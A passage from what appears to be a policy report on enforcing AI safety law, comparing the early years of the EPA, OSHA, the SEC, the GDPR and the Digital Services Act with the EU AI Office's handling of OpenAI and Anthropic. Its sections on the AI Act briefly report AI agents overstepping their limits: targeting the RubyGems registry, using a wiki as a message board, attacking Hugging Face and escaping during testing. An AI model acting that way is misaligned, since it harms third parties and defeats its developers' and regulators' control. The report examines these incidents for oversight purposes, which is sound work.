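More surprisingly, Harrington finds that a firm can have reason to comply even when the expected fine is lower than the cost of compliance. A target firm that complies earns a chance to return to the group that the agency rarely checks. In this example, if the firm values next year's money at 95% of this year's, a maximum fine of about $325,000 would be enough to make it comply. Its expected fine would be $130,000, less than half the cost of complying.

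The drawback is that the other two-thirds keep breaking the rule because their first violation goes unpunished. A regulator might accept that when the result is a little extra river pollution, but not when it is dangerous AI models. It can still use part of this approach by requiring more of developers with worse records, while penalising serious first violations.

### What escalation did for American air pollution

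The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a similar system for factories and power plants. It fines repeat offenders more and can designate them "high priority violators", which brings closer scrutiny. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated the effect of basing enforcement on a plant's record. According to Figueiredo's summary of the study, the sample included 107,705 factories.

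No part of the country had dropped escalation, so the researchers had no comparison group. Instead, they built a model in which each plant decides when to invest in equipment that cuts pollution, knowing that another violation could bring a larger fine or the high-priority label. From the plants' actual investments, they inferred how much the plants wanted to avoid buying the equipment, paying fines and getting the label. They then used the model to predict what the plants would do if the EPA treated every violation alike, regardless of the plant's history.

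Without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and the EPA would have to raise fines by 519% to keep damage at its existing level. Even if the model overstates the effect by half, escalation greatly reduces the fines needed to limit pollution.

These figures support making penalties depend on a firm's record, which is only part of cooperative escalation. Blundell and colleagues compared rising fines with flat ones but did not test whether inspectors should begin with friendly advice. Like the paper mills, the plants had a known remedy, in their case equipment they could buy.

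### When firms think the penalty is unfair

Escalation can fail even when a regulator has a large fine available. In *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), the legal scholar Christine Parker studied the Australian competition regulator's campaign against cartels, in which companies secretly agree on prices. Fines were often too small to outweigh the profits, so the regulator also tried to persuade managers that price-fixing was morally wrong. Many business people disagreed and saw a tough penalty as persecution over a technical offence.

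The regulator was then trapped, because companies had no reason to take the law seriously if it went easy on them, and if it escalated, they complained to politicians, who could cut its powers or support. Tit for tat depends on a punished firm recognising the punishment as a response to its own misconduct. A firm that thinks the rule or the regulator is unfair may see the same penalty as the first hostile move and retaliate.

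AI developers are less likely to dismiss the purpose of safety rules. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and Soares reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. A company whose leader has warned about catastrophic risk will find it awkward to call a safety rule pointless. It can more easily object that a regulator has chosen the wrong company, as OpenAI did when California sued, or stretched the law too far, as lawyers are already arguing in Europe.

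Parker later tested the theory with Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009), using a survey of large Australian businesses about their dealings with the same competition regulator. Nielsen and Parker examined whether officials had answered cooperation with leniency and resistance with toughness, and whether companies treated that way behaved better afterwards. Few companies described enforcement that closely followed the pyramid, and there was only modest evidence that it improved compliance where it did occur. Companies were reporting on their own conduct, which makes the results less reliable. But the finding that escalation is rare in practice is a useful warning that a regulator can believe it is escalating without the firm noticing.

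### Advice with and without penalties

American studies of chemical plants come closer to testing the cooperative attitude itself. *Coercive vs. cooperative enforcement* (Earnhart and Glicksman, 2015) contrasts a coercive approach, which uses inflexible sanctions to deter violations, with a cooperative one, which relies on flexibility and assistance. A companion study (Earnhart and Glicksman, 2015) found that plants with a more cooperative or more stable relationship with their regulator generally audited their own compliance with wastewater limits more often.

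The link between friendlier inspectors and more self-audits is encouraging because self-audits are part of a plant's capacity to comply, not just a response to a threat. But the direction of cause is uncertain, because inspectors may simply be friendlier to plants that already audit themselves. And plants that described their relationship with inspectors as completely fair audited themselves less often, which does not fit the simple explanation that better treatment produces more effort.

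A later study, *Effect of Cooperative Enforcement Strategies on Wastewater Management* (Raff and Earnhart, 2018), found that greater cooperation undermined the effect of more severe enforcement on how plants managed their wastewater. Plants used to a friendly regulator may doubt that a penalty marks a lasting change, or may resent the penalty more. Either explanation is a problem for the pyramid, which depends on the upper levels working on the same firms that the regulator has been advising.

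Research on workplace safety is clearer about the effect of having no penalties at all. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Regulatory Enforcement* (Tompa and colleagues, 2016) reviewed international studies and found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. Shimshack and Ward found the same pattern at paper mills, where fines reduced violations and formal warnings had no detectable effect.

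Differences between the workplaces, rather than the penalties, may explain part of this gap. Inspectors fine employers when they find serious hazards, so fined workplaces have more to fix than those that pass inspection. Still, if advice alone were very effective, some of its effect should appear in the studies of inspections without penalties.

A Norwegian cluster-randomised trial avoided this problem by assigning treatments at random to whole home-care services, not individual employees. The country's Labour Inspection Authority worked with municipal services, whose staff often suffer from heavy lifting and time pressure. Some services received labour inspections, some received guidance through workshops, and a control group received neither. Neither inspections nor guidance clearly reduced sick leave or improved employees' health compared with the control group.

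The trial does not show that guidance is worse than inspection, since neither had much effect. Sick leave is an indirect measure, and a service may have improved its procedures without any change in sick leave. A manager can also learn in a workshop why staff need more time with each patient but still have no budget to hire anyone. Developers without methods for measuring catastrophic risk face a similar obstacle.

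### The Maine 200 programme

In 1993 OSHA tried a bolder version of cooperation in Maine. It picked 200 employers that together accounted for almost half of the state's workplace injuries and offered each a choice. If an employer agreed to survey its workplaces for hazards, fix the hazards it found and set up a safety programme involving its workers, OSHA would give it low priority for inspection. Employers that refused would go on a list for thorough inspections.

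Nearly all the employers chose to cooperate. According to the federal government, over the first two years they identified about 14 times as many hazards as OSHA's inspectors could have cited, and almost six in ten reduced their injury rates. The programme got firms to do work that OSHA didn't have the staff to do. The injury figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because OSHA chose employers with unusually bad records, which tend to improve by chance. The hazard count is more convincing, because an employer has to build some capacity for inspection before it can find hazards.

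OSHA then extended the idea nationwide with its Cooperative Compliance Program, announced in 1997. It put more than 12,000 workplaces on an inspection list and offered to cut their chance of inspection by 70% to 90% if they joined. To join, an employer had to adopt a safety programme that went beyond the law in some respects, for example by following voluntary industry standards.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington struck the programme down in *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Labor* (1999). OSHA argued that participation was voluntary and that it was only deciding whom to inspect. The court disagreed because employers who refused faced an almost certain inspection. OSHA was using that pressure to impose new duties, so it had in effect made a rule, and the law required it to publish a proposal and consider public comments first.

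OSHA's mistake was to skip the public procedure for making rules while asking firms for more than the law already required. The judges did not forbid cooperation or lighter inspection for good firms. An American AI enforcer could make the same mistake if it promised to leave developers alone in return for safeguards that the statute does not require. New York's new office can avoid this by using its power to make rules. California's attorney general cannot make rules about the content of safety frameworks, and so would have to stay closer to what SB 53 requires.

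### Dialogue under the AI Act

Among AI laws, the AI Act comes closest to following the enforcement pyramid. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and answering providers' questions. These dialogues began in the year before the office could fine anyone. The Commission said it would continue and probably intensify them once it had formal powers, which it may use where dialogue is not enough.

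Two articles of the Act build further dialogue into the formal process. Under Article 92, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue about a provider's internal tests and safeguards before it demands access to a model for an evaluation. Under Article 93, it may hold another before it orders a provider to act. If the provider offers commitments during that second dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies settle investigations without being found to have broken the law by promising to change their behaviour.

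Binding commitments could be the most useful level of the pyramid for a regulator that is still learning. The provider knows its own systems and can propose a safeguard that works. The Commission can then check compliance with a specific promise instead of the vague duty to "assess and mitigate" risk. But closing a case without a finding leaves other providers unsure what the law requires, unless the Commission publishes the commitments in detail.

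By early December 2026 the Commission had used only the lower levels against OpenAI and Anthropic, as a spokesperson quoted by Stanciuc confirmed.

| Level, from the base up | What the AI Office can do | Use with OpenAI and Anthropic by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Hold technical compliance dialogues | In use before the formal requests |
| Formal questions | Demand documents and answers | Requests confirmed in October, more detailed questions in November |
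| Evaluation | Test the model or appoint experts to do it | No formal evaluation announced |
| Negotiated safeguards | Make a provider's commitments binding | None announced |
| Orders and fines | Require safeguards and fine the provider | None announced |
| Market removal | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Mentioned publicly in September as an extreme option |

The Commission promises extra trust to companies that sign the Code of Practice, which raises the reward for cooperating in the payoff table. But a company gets that trust by signing, before anyone knows how well it will keep its promises. In Harrington's model and in the EPA's practice, trust depends on past conduct instead. OpenAI and Anthropic both had serious incidents after signing the code, so a signature alone is a poor reason for lighter scrutiny.

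### From voluntary documents to formal requests

On 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office gained its formal powers, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reported that senior Commission officials thought developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), a Commission official said the office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

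Researchers and civil-society groups wanted the Commission to move faster. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an open letter to the Commission, argued that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Firms learn quickly how strict a new regulator is, so the effects of a long initial period of talk can be hard to undo.

The dialogue had left gaps. On 11 September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed an official report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that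 they had tried to exploit security flaws.

Sources disagree about another incident, in which OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had reported it, but Euractiv wrote eleven days later that it had not. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but is somewhat unclear about how serious an incident must be. OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack, the worst of the three, so it may have interpreted the duty narrowly rather than hidden everything it knew.

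In either case, the AI Office still lacked full information after a year of regular contact. This is the weak point in the repeated game. If q, the chance that the regulator notices evasion, is low, friendly relations can continue while the firm breaks the rules. The RubyGems case also illustrates that outside researchers are valuable because they can alert a regulator to events that a company has missed or decided not to report.

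The Commission's tone changed the day the researchers published. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and added that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents. Around the same time, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which gave EU officials information beyond the companies' own descriptions.

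By October the AI Office had moved on to formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 9 October its Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission, and both companies received more questions in November.

This is roughly the cooperative escalation that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. The office first accepted voluntary documents, found them inadequate and moved up one level. About three months passed between OpenAI's first disclosure and the confirmed formal requests, which is slow if the same failure could recur in the next training run. The open letter summarised by Uuk urges the EU to continue up the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. A more modest next step would be an evaluation or binding commitments. OpenAI had already said in August that it was isolating its tests better and limiting their internet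 access. Making those promises binding would let the AI Office check whether the company kept them.

### Can the Commission regulate a model in testing?

Before it takes that step, the Commission has to show that the incidents fall outside the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped during development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays his comments and an unnamed Commission official's reply. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as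 happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

The Commission has taken a broader position elsewhere, telling Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. If that is right, the duty already applies during testing, and a provider could breach it even if no escape occurs. The official's version ties enforcement to the consequences of the test, so a company could comply with that reading and still be in breach under the broader one.

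Parts of the law support the Commission, but not conclusively. Providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty starts before release, though this does not prove that every other duty starts at the same time. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase fits a deliberate trial outside the laboratory better than an accident. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation centered on placing products on the market, and told Soares that its application to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions."

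The practical case for the broader reading is strong. If the Act covered only released models, a developer could run its most dangerous experiments outside the regulator's authority, even though the recent accidents happened in experiments. The legal case is less certain, and a court will probably have to settle it.

This uncertainty weakens the top of the pyramid. Withdrawing a product from the market does little to a model that was never on sale. The researcher Harshvardhan Pandit also pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit suggested checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code of Practice, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident, and clarifying what safeguards regulators could demand. One such safeguard could be restricting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

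Politics weakens the threat further. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. A recall would also take a popular tool away from European businesses and consumers. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have reason to think that the Commission would hesitate to impose a large fine or a recall, so a moderate fine or a binding safeguard is a more believable threat than a recall. The Commission would strengthen its position by using one of these measures soon, on a duty that nobody disputes, such as the duty to answer an information request truthfully.

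### South Korea's grace period

South Korea postponed punishment for everyone. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and includes safety duties for very large models. The Ministry of Science and ICT promised not to impose fines for at least a year and opened a help desk for companies. It said it would investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or other grave harm.

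A grace period suits firms that want to comply but don't yet know how. They can ask questions without fearing that they will reveal a violation, and the ministry learns from the questions which parts of the law are unclear. But a firm that makes no effort gets the same leniency. Under cooperative escalation, a regulator would increase the pressure on that firm when it first refuses to comply, whereas in South Korea the firm can wait until the grace period ends.

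Even then it would have little to fear from the fine, because the maximum is 30 million won (about $20,000), which OpenAI earns in roughly 13 seconds. The fine and the bad publicity may be enough to encourage a small Korean start-up to comply. But for the largest foreign developers, the enforcement pyramid has plenty of cooperative measures at its base and almost no serious penalties at the top.

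The EU also gave providers a year without fines, but it held individual dialogues with them during that year, and much larger penalties would become available on a known date. South Korea could get some of the same benefit by recording which firms use the help desk and which correct their mistakes, then investigating first those that did neither.

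## What did regulators do in their first years?

Other regulators have had to enforce new rules before they had much experience. The Environmental Protection Agency, OSHA and the SEC each started with a different strategy, and their records are long enough to show how those strategies turned out. Two recent EU laws, on data protection and online platforms, have shorter records but cover some of the same companies as the AI Act.

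### The EPA's warnings and lawsuits

President Richard Nixon created the EPA in December 1970 by merging 15 units from older parts of the government. It started with more than 5,000 employees, according to *The Guardian* (Williams, 1993), a history published by the agency, compared with 36 in the EU's AI evaluation unit. But the EPA's employees brought their old employers' views with them. The pesticide staff, for example, came from the Department of Agriculture, which had defended the insecticide DDT, and they also defended it to the EPA's first head, William Ruckelshaus. In 1971, Ruckelshaus refused to suspend DDT immediately, and he banned most uses only in June 1972, after long hearings.

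Ruckelshaus moved much faster on water pollution. As a young state lawyer in Indiana, he had toured the dirtiest rivers with an engineer, collected samples and called the polluters before a state board. Seven days after taking over the EPA, he told a meeting of mayors that the agency was serving formal notices on Atlanta, Detroit and Cleveland, giving them 180 days to stop violating water-quality standards. The agency's own memoir, *Environmental Regulation*, describes these as lawsuits, but Williams and Wisman (1985), in *EPA History (1970-1985)*, both describe them as warnings that a suit might follow. This famous opening was therefore closer to quick, very public escalation than to pure prosecution.

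In its first year the EPA referred 152 cases to the Justice Department, most of them about water. It relied partly on a law from 1899 because Congress had not finished writing a new one. William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first administrator, had wanted to use the courts as a last resort, but many companies had spent the 1960s agreeing to clean-up schedules with state officials and then ignoring them, knowing the states would not enforce them.

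One early defendant was Armco Steel, whose Houston plant put more than half a ton of toxic chemicals into a shipping channel every day. In September 1971, nine months after the referral, a judge ordered it to stop all discharges into the channel. Armco's president complained to Nixon that 300 workers would lose their jobs at once, and a White House aide pressed the EPA to accept a 60-day delay. EPA staff found that Armco had planned the layoffs before the case, but the company agreed to install proven treatment equipment only after a newspaper revealed that it had contributed significantly to Nixon's campaign. The EPA won partly by luck, and an AI enforcer that starts with a powerful company should expect similar pressure.

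Ruckelshaus also chose carefully where to enforce. Water standards had existed for years, and local groups could identify the factory responsible. Air standards were newer, and much of the smog came from ordinary drivers. When the EPA proposed a surcharge on more than 90,000 parking spaces in downtown Los Angeles, businesses, unions and politicians objected, and the agency backed down. It did better with manufacturers. Carmakers agreed to fit catalytic converters, and the agency estimated that industry emitted 14% less dust, smoke and soot in 1974 than in 1970, and 25% less sulphur dioxide.

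The effect on water quality is harder to judge. *Environmental Regulation* credits the early suits with improving it in the three cities, but Congress also passed a much stronger water law in 1972 and spent billions of dollars on treatment plants. The suits gave the EPA a reputation for toughness, but they did not make compliance routine, which required thousands of plants to run their equipment properly every day. *More Effective Action by the Environmental Protection Agency Needed* (1978), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed discharge reports from 165 permit holders and found widespread and frequent violations.

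### The retreat of 1981 to 1983

Anne Gorsuch, later Anne Burford, took over the EPA in May 1981 under President Ronald Reagan, who had promised to relieve business of regulation. She thought the agency was grossly overstaffed. According to Wisman, it lost 4,365 employees, nearly all because it did not replace people who left. Its operating budget fell by 23% in two years. *Scott Pruitt, You've Been Warned*, published by the environmental group NRDC, reports that Gorsuch cut referrals to the Justice Department by three-quarters and relied on "voluntary compliance" by industry. GAO's *Wastewater Dischargers Are Not Complying With EPA Pollution Control Permits* (1983) reports a smaller fall for water permits, where the EPA's formal enforcement actions dropped by 41% between 1980 and 1982.

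Some evidence supported Gorsuch's defenders. *EPA Journal* (1982), the agency's magazine, announced a new criminal enforcement unit. When the EPA withdrew 43 cases it had sent to the Justice Department, it said it wanted to concentrate on environmentally significant ones. GAO's *Impact of Budget Reductions on EPA Programs* (1982) found no obvious impropriety in the withdrawals, although some files did not record the reasons.

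Compliance was already poor when the retreat began. The auditors took a random sample of 531 large dischargers in six states and estimated that 82% had exceeded their permit limits at least once in 18 months. About a quarter had exceeded a limit by at least half for four months in a row. Those 18 months began in October 1980, almost eight months before Gorsuch arrived, and the auditors had found similar problems in 1978 and 1980. The EPA disputed their definition of a significant violation and said that compliance was slowly improving. We can't tell from these figures how much worse the retreat made compliance.

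The same audit is more useful on why plants broke the rules. Towns ran 69% of the plants with the serious violations. The most common causes included too few staff, poorly trained operators, broken equipment and more sewage than the plant could treat. While towns waited for federal grants, the EPA and the states generally exempted them from enforcement, so a town could stay in violation for years. Neither the exemption nor a lawsuit alone would have trained the operators.

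The EPA also could not impose fines for permit violations itself, a problem California's attorney general shares under SB 53. The EPA had to send each case to the Justice Department for litigation, which the auditors considered too slow and expensive for small cases and a weaker deterrent than a prompt fine.

Gorsuch resigned in March 1983, after the House of Representatives had held her in contempt for withholding documents about hazardous-waste sites. Reagan brought back Ruckelshaus, who expected frustrated staff to rush into court and perhaps treat companies unfairly. But eight months later, in a speech printed in EPA Journal's *Discharging Enforcement Responsibilities* (1984), he complained that there might be "more pussycats in the tank than tigers." The agency had issued only 35 orders under the main hazardous-waste law in the latest quarter, although auditors had reported that 80%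 of the facilities were out of compliance. Staff told him that enforcement was the states' job, that nobody knew who was responsible, and that they lacked people and guidance.

Enforcement did recover. A former Justice Department lawyer, writing for the Environmental Law Institute, remembers Ruckelshaus's second term as the start of its heyday. Yet as late as 1991, GAO told Congress that the EPA and the states were reluctant to act strongly against water polluters. The retreat had lasted less than two years, but a new head with a clear message could not reverse it in a few months, because experienced people had left and the remaining staff had lost the habit of bringing cases. An AI enforcer with a few dozen specialists could lose its expertise faster, since the companies it supervises would readily hire them.

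### OSHA's borrowed rulebook

Congress made most of the early decisions for OSHA. A law passed in December 1970 gave the agency two years to adopt existing federal standards and "consensus standards", which private bodies such as the American National Standards Institute had written with extensive participation from industry. OSHA published its first set of standards on 29 May 1971, about a month after the law took effect, and adopted more than 4,000 general rules in its first year.

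Adopting existing private standards looked like a sensible way for OSHA, a new agency, to make up for its lack of expertise. Industry had helped to write the standards, so companies could hardly call them unworkable. But private committees had meant many of them as advice that companies could adapt to their circumstances, and OSHA made them legally binding, including rules on the shape of toilet seats and the height of fire extinguishers. Another rule banned ice in drinking water and dated from when people cut ice from dirty ponds.

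OSHA's enforcement of these rules made matters worse. The law required inspectors to issue a citation when they found a violation, so they could not visit just to give advice. They were also inexperienced. OSHA opened its training institute only in January 1972, when it was already responsible for about 3.5 million workplaces. It was much easier for a new inspector to measure the height of a fire extinguisher than to judge whether a chemical process was dangerous, and the great majority of early citations were for violations that OSHA did not class as serious.

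In *Going by the Book* (1982), the political scientists Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan called it unreasonable to enforce a rule literally where doing so did not make anyone safer, and argued that this also damages compliance elsewhere. A manager cited for trivial faults, they argued, stops telling inspectors about real hazards and does only what the rules require. They wanted inspectors with enough technical knowledge to see which violations mattered and enough discretion to overlook the rest.

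Small businesses turned OSHA into a national symbol of bad government. In 1976 Congress stopped it from fining most employers for a first set of minor violations. In 1978 an Idaho plumbing and electrical business owner who had turned away an inspector won a Supreme Court ruling that OSHA needs a warrant if an employer refuses entry.

OSHA changed course in stages. In 1975 it created a free consultation programme, separate from inspections, so that small employers could ask for help without risking a fine. In 1978 it revoked 928 provisions that had little to do with safety or health and made up about 10% of the words in its standards, according to the Department of Labor's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)*. The early effort seems to have done little for workers. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found no significant effect on injury rates between 1972 and 1975, whereas the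 later Californian study of random inspections found a clear effect.

The trivial rules were embarrassing, but the borrowed health rules may have done more lasting harm. OSHA's first standards included exposure limits for more than 400 toxic substances. Many of the limits were already dated, and some remain in force. OSHA tried to update hundreds of them at once in 1989, but a federal appeals court struck down the new limits in 1992 because the agency had not justified each one. If an AI regulator turns today's safety frameworks into binding standards, it may still be enforcing them long after developers have found better methods.

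### The SEC and the exchanges

The SEC also borrowed from industry, but it left much of the checking to industry. After the crash of 1929, President Franklin Roosevelt rejected a draft law that depended too much on cooperation and asked for "a bill with teeth", according to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required stock exchanges to register with the new commission and, as the society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump* explains, to follow principles of self-regulation. An exchange wrote rules for its brokers and disciplined those who broke them, while the SEC supervised the exchange.

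The SEC started with more knowledge than the EPA or OSHA. It took over staff who had spent a year administering an earlier securities law at the Federal Trade Commission. Its first chairman, Joseph P. Kennedy, had made a fortune on the stock market and knew how traders manipulated prices. His successor, James Landis, had helped draft the new laws. Time's 1930s profile *Intellectual on the Spot* describes Landis as cautious and legalistic. He allowed Wall Street to "regulate itself" and used his powers only against gross manipulators.

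Misconduct by brokers is harder to count than pollution from a pipe, so most of the evidence on compliance comes from scandals. At the New York Stock Exchange, self-regulation left the old leadership in control, dominated by Richard Whitney, the exchange's former president and the loudest opponent of the new law. In 1938 Whitney was exposed for stealing from customers and from a fund for the families of dead members. The next SEC chairman, William O. Douglas, was already pressing the exchange to reform, and after the scandal it adopted a new constitution and a paid, full-time president. Douglas still wanted exchanges to do the daily policing, but with the government in reserve, like a loaded shotgun behind the door. Ruckelshaus later used a similar image when he called the EPA the "gorilla in the closet" that states needed to frighten polluters.

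Accountants did the other half of the checking. Companies that sold securities to the public had to have independent accountants certify their financial statements, and in 1938 the SEC largely let the profession decide what good accounting was. Later that year investigators discovered that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, did not exist. As was normal practice, its auditors had examined the paperwork for goods in warehouses without inspecting the goods. Within a year the profession told auditors to watch companies count their stock and to confirm with customers what they owed. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could repeat this mistake if they check that a developer has filed its safety test results but never rerun any of the tests.

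The SEC's system needed regular supervision, which costs money. By 1960 the commission was suffering from "budget starvation", according to an official study by Landis, who was then advising President John F. Kennedy (quoted in Federal Bar Association, 2016). A new chairman, William Cary, used the study to win more funding. He also persuaded Congress to authorise an investigation of whether the exchanges' rules, which the SEC had relied on for more than 25 years, protected investors adequately.

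### Slow fines under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Campaigners complained about Google within days, and in January 2019 the French regulator fined it €50 million because it had not clearly explained how it used personal data or obtained valid consent for personalised advertising. The decision came quickly, but the fine was little more than 1% of the maximum.

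Most GDPR cases against large technology companies went to Ireland, where many have their European headquarters. The Irish regulator did not fine one of them until December 2020, when it ordered Twitter to pay €450,000 for reporting a data breach late and documenting it poorly. Regulators in other countries had objected to Ireland's draft decision, and a European board had to settle the dispute. Larger penalties came later, including €1.2 billion for Meta in 2023. Christoph blames the slow enforcement on the division of responsibility among 27 national authorities, some of them short of staff. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models because the Commission imposes the fines itself.

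Companies started to build compliance capacity when regulators had imposed few large fines under the GDPR. By one industry estimate, about 500,000 organisations had registered a data protection officer within a year of the law taking effect. The GDPR is fairly clear about who must appoint an officer and what the officer does, and the threat of a large fine gave companies a reason to appoint one.

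Behaviour changed less. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 British websites that used popular software meant to help them comply with the law when asking visitors to accept tracking. Only 11.8% met the minimum conditions that the researchers derived from European law, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept, so most of the websites were probably collecting consent unlawfully.

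### Early cases under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is a closer match for the AI Act, since the Commission enforces it directly against a small number of very large companies. Its duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X that December and against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta over the next few months. The Commission had experienced competition lawyers and more staff than the AI Office, but Christoph notes that none of these proceedings led to a fine in the first year.

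The first result was a commitment from TikTok to withdraw a rewards feature from the EU. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, because TikTok had launched the feature in France and Spain without first assessing whether it was addictive. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August, 105 days after the case began, the Commission made the commitment legally binding. TikTok gave up one small feature in two countries, so the speed is weak evidence of how a company would react to a demand that affected its main product.

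The first fine took much longer. In December 2025, two years after opening the case, the Commission fined X €120 million over its misleading blue checkmarks, its inadequate archive of advertisements and its refusal to give researchers access to public data. The Commission had started with duties that an official could check by using the website, and was still investigating the harder question of whether X did enough to limit the risk from illegal content.

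Christoph argues that the early proceedings had an effect even without fines, because platforms that might have treated the law as a formality changed their approach when they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing findings. This is plausible, and LinkedIn's response to an information request fits it. But X was the first target, and its case took two years to reach a penalty, so formal proceedings do not change every company's behavior.

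### Lessons from several cases and from one

| Regulator or law | Opening strategy | Staff and knowledge | Early compliance | Change of course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 1970 | Public warnings, then suits against cities and large companies | More than 5,000 inherited staff with conflicting views | Some large polluters cleaned up, but permit violations were widespread by 1978 | Retreat from 1981, slow recovery from 1983 |
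| OSHA, 1971 | Industry standards made binding, with a citation for every violation found | New inspectors, trained from 1972 | No clear effect on injuries up to 1975 | Free advice from 1975, 928 provisions revoked in 1978 |
| SEC, 1934 | Exchanges and accountants did much of the checking | Market insiders, law professors and inherited staff | Exchanges registered, but scandals exposed weak checks | Pressure on exchanges from 1937, review of their rules in the 1960s |
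| GDPR, 2018 | National regulators acted on complaints and breach reports | 27 countries with very unequal resources | Many new compliance officers, but many unlawful consent forms | Larger fines from 2021 |
| Digital Services Act, 2023 | Information requests and formal proceedings | Central team with competition-law experience | One quick commitment, slow progress on harder duties | First fine in December 2025 |

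The best-supported lesson is that cooperation achieves little when nobody is ready to enforce it. American companies ignored the schedules they had agreed with states before 1970, and the New York Stock Exchange kept its old leadership until Douglas threatened to step in. *Competing Visions* (Rechtschaffen, 2000) describes a Canadian government study of British Columbia's forest industry, where a period of voluntary compliance barely changed mills' pollution discharges and enforcement then cut them dramatically.

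The EPA and the SEC both lost strength when their funding fell, so an early reputation for toughness does not last by itself. Regulators also often seem to start with duties that are easy to check, as the European Commission did with X and Ireland did with Twitter. But an easily checked rule can be pointless, as OSHA's rule on toilet seats was. Under SB 53, a missing safety framework matters because the rest of the law depends on it, while posting a framework in the wrong format is a trivial violation.

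Other lessons each rest on a single agency. Only the EPA built its reputation by confronting famous offenders in its first weeks. OSHA was alone in provoking a national backlash by adopting industry standards wholesale. The SEC relied on industry rules for decades without a backlash, perhaps because brokers dealt with their own exchange and seldom with a federal inspector. The evidence that an agency recovers slowly from a deliberate retreat also comes only from the EPA.

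Circumstances shaped each agency's strategy, so the results are weak evidence about which strategy works best. Ruckelshaus sued water polluters because the public supported him and the violations were flagrant. The SEC could delegate because exchanges and accounting firms already existed. OSHA had little choice, since Congress had told it to adopt the standards and issue the citations. If the SEC had had to regulate millions of scattered workplaces, as OSHA did, delegation might have failed there too.

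The same problem affects claims about individual programmes. Rechtschaffen reports that workplaces in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Program, which exempts them from routine inspections, had injury rates 45% below their industries' average in 1996. But an employer needed an outstanding safety record to join, so the members would probably have had fewer injuries anyway.

A study by Kathryn Harrison, which Rechtschaffen also describes, offers a fairer comparison. It covered pulp and paper mills in the United States and Canada, which had very similar rules but enforced them differently. Canadian regulators preferred cooperation, and about 69% of mills there met the limits on oxygen-depleting waste, compared with 86% to 98% in the United States. For suspended solids, 59% of Canadian mills and 92% of American mills met the limits. The two countries' mills may have differed in age and equipment, and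 politics shaped each country's approach, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the difference in enforcement.

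## How can a regulator enforce rules it cannot yet check?

American and Canadian regulators treated pulp mills differently, but both could measure what the mills discharged. Nobody can measure the chance that an AI model will help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control, so an enforcer has to judge the developer's tests, safeguards and reasoning. That takes people who could do the developer's safety work themselves, most of whom work for developers.

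### The AI Office's experts

Press counts of the AI Office's safety specialists range from 36 to about 40. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article that put the AI safety unit at about 40 people in September and said it was still building its technical expertise. These figures probably describe much the same team.

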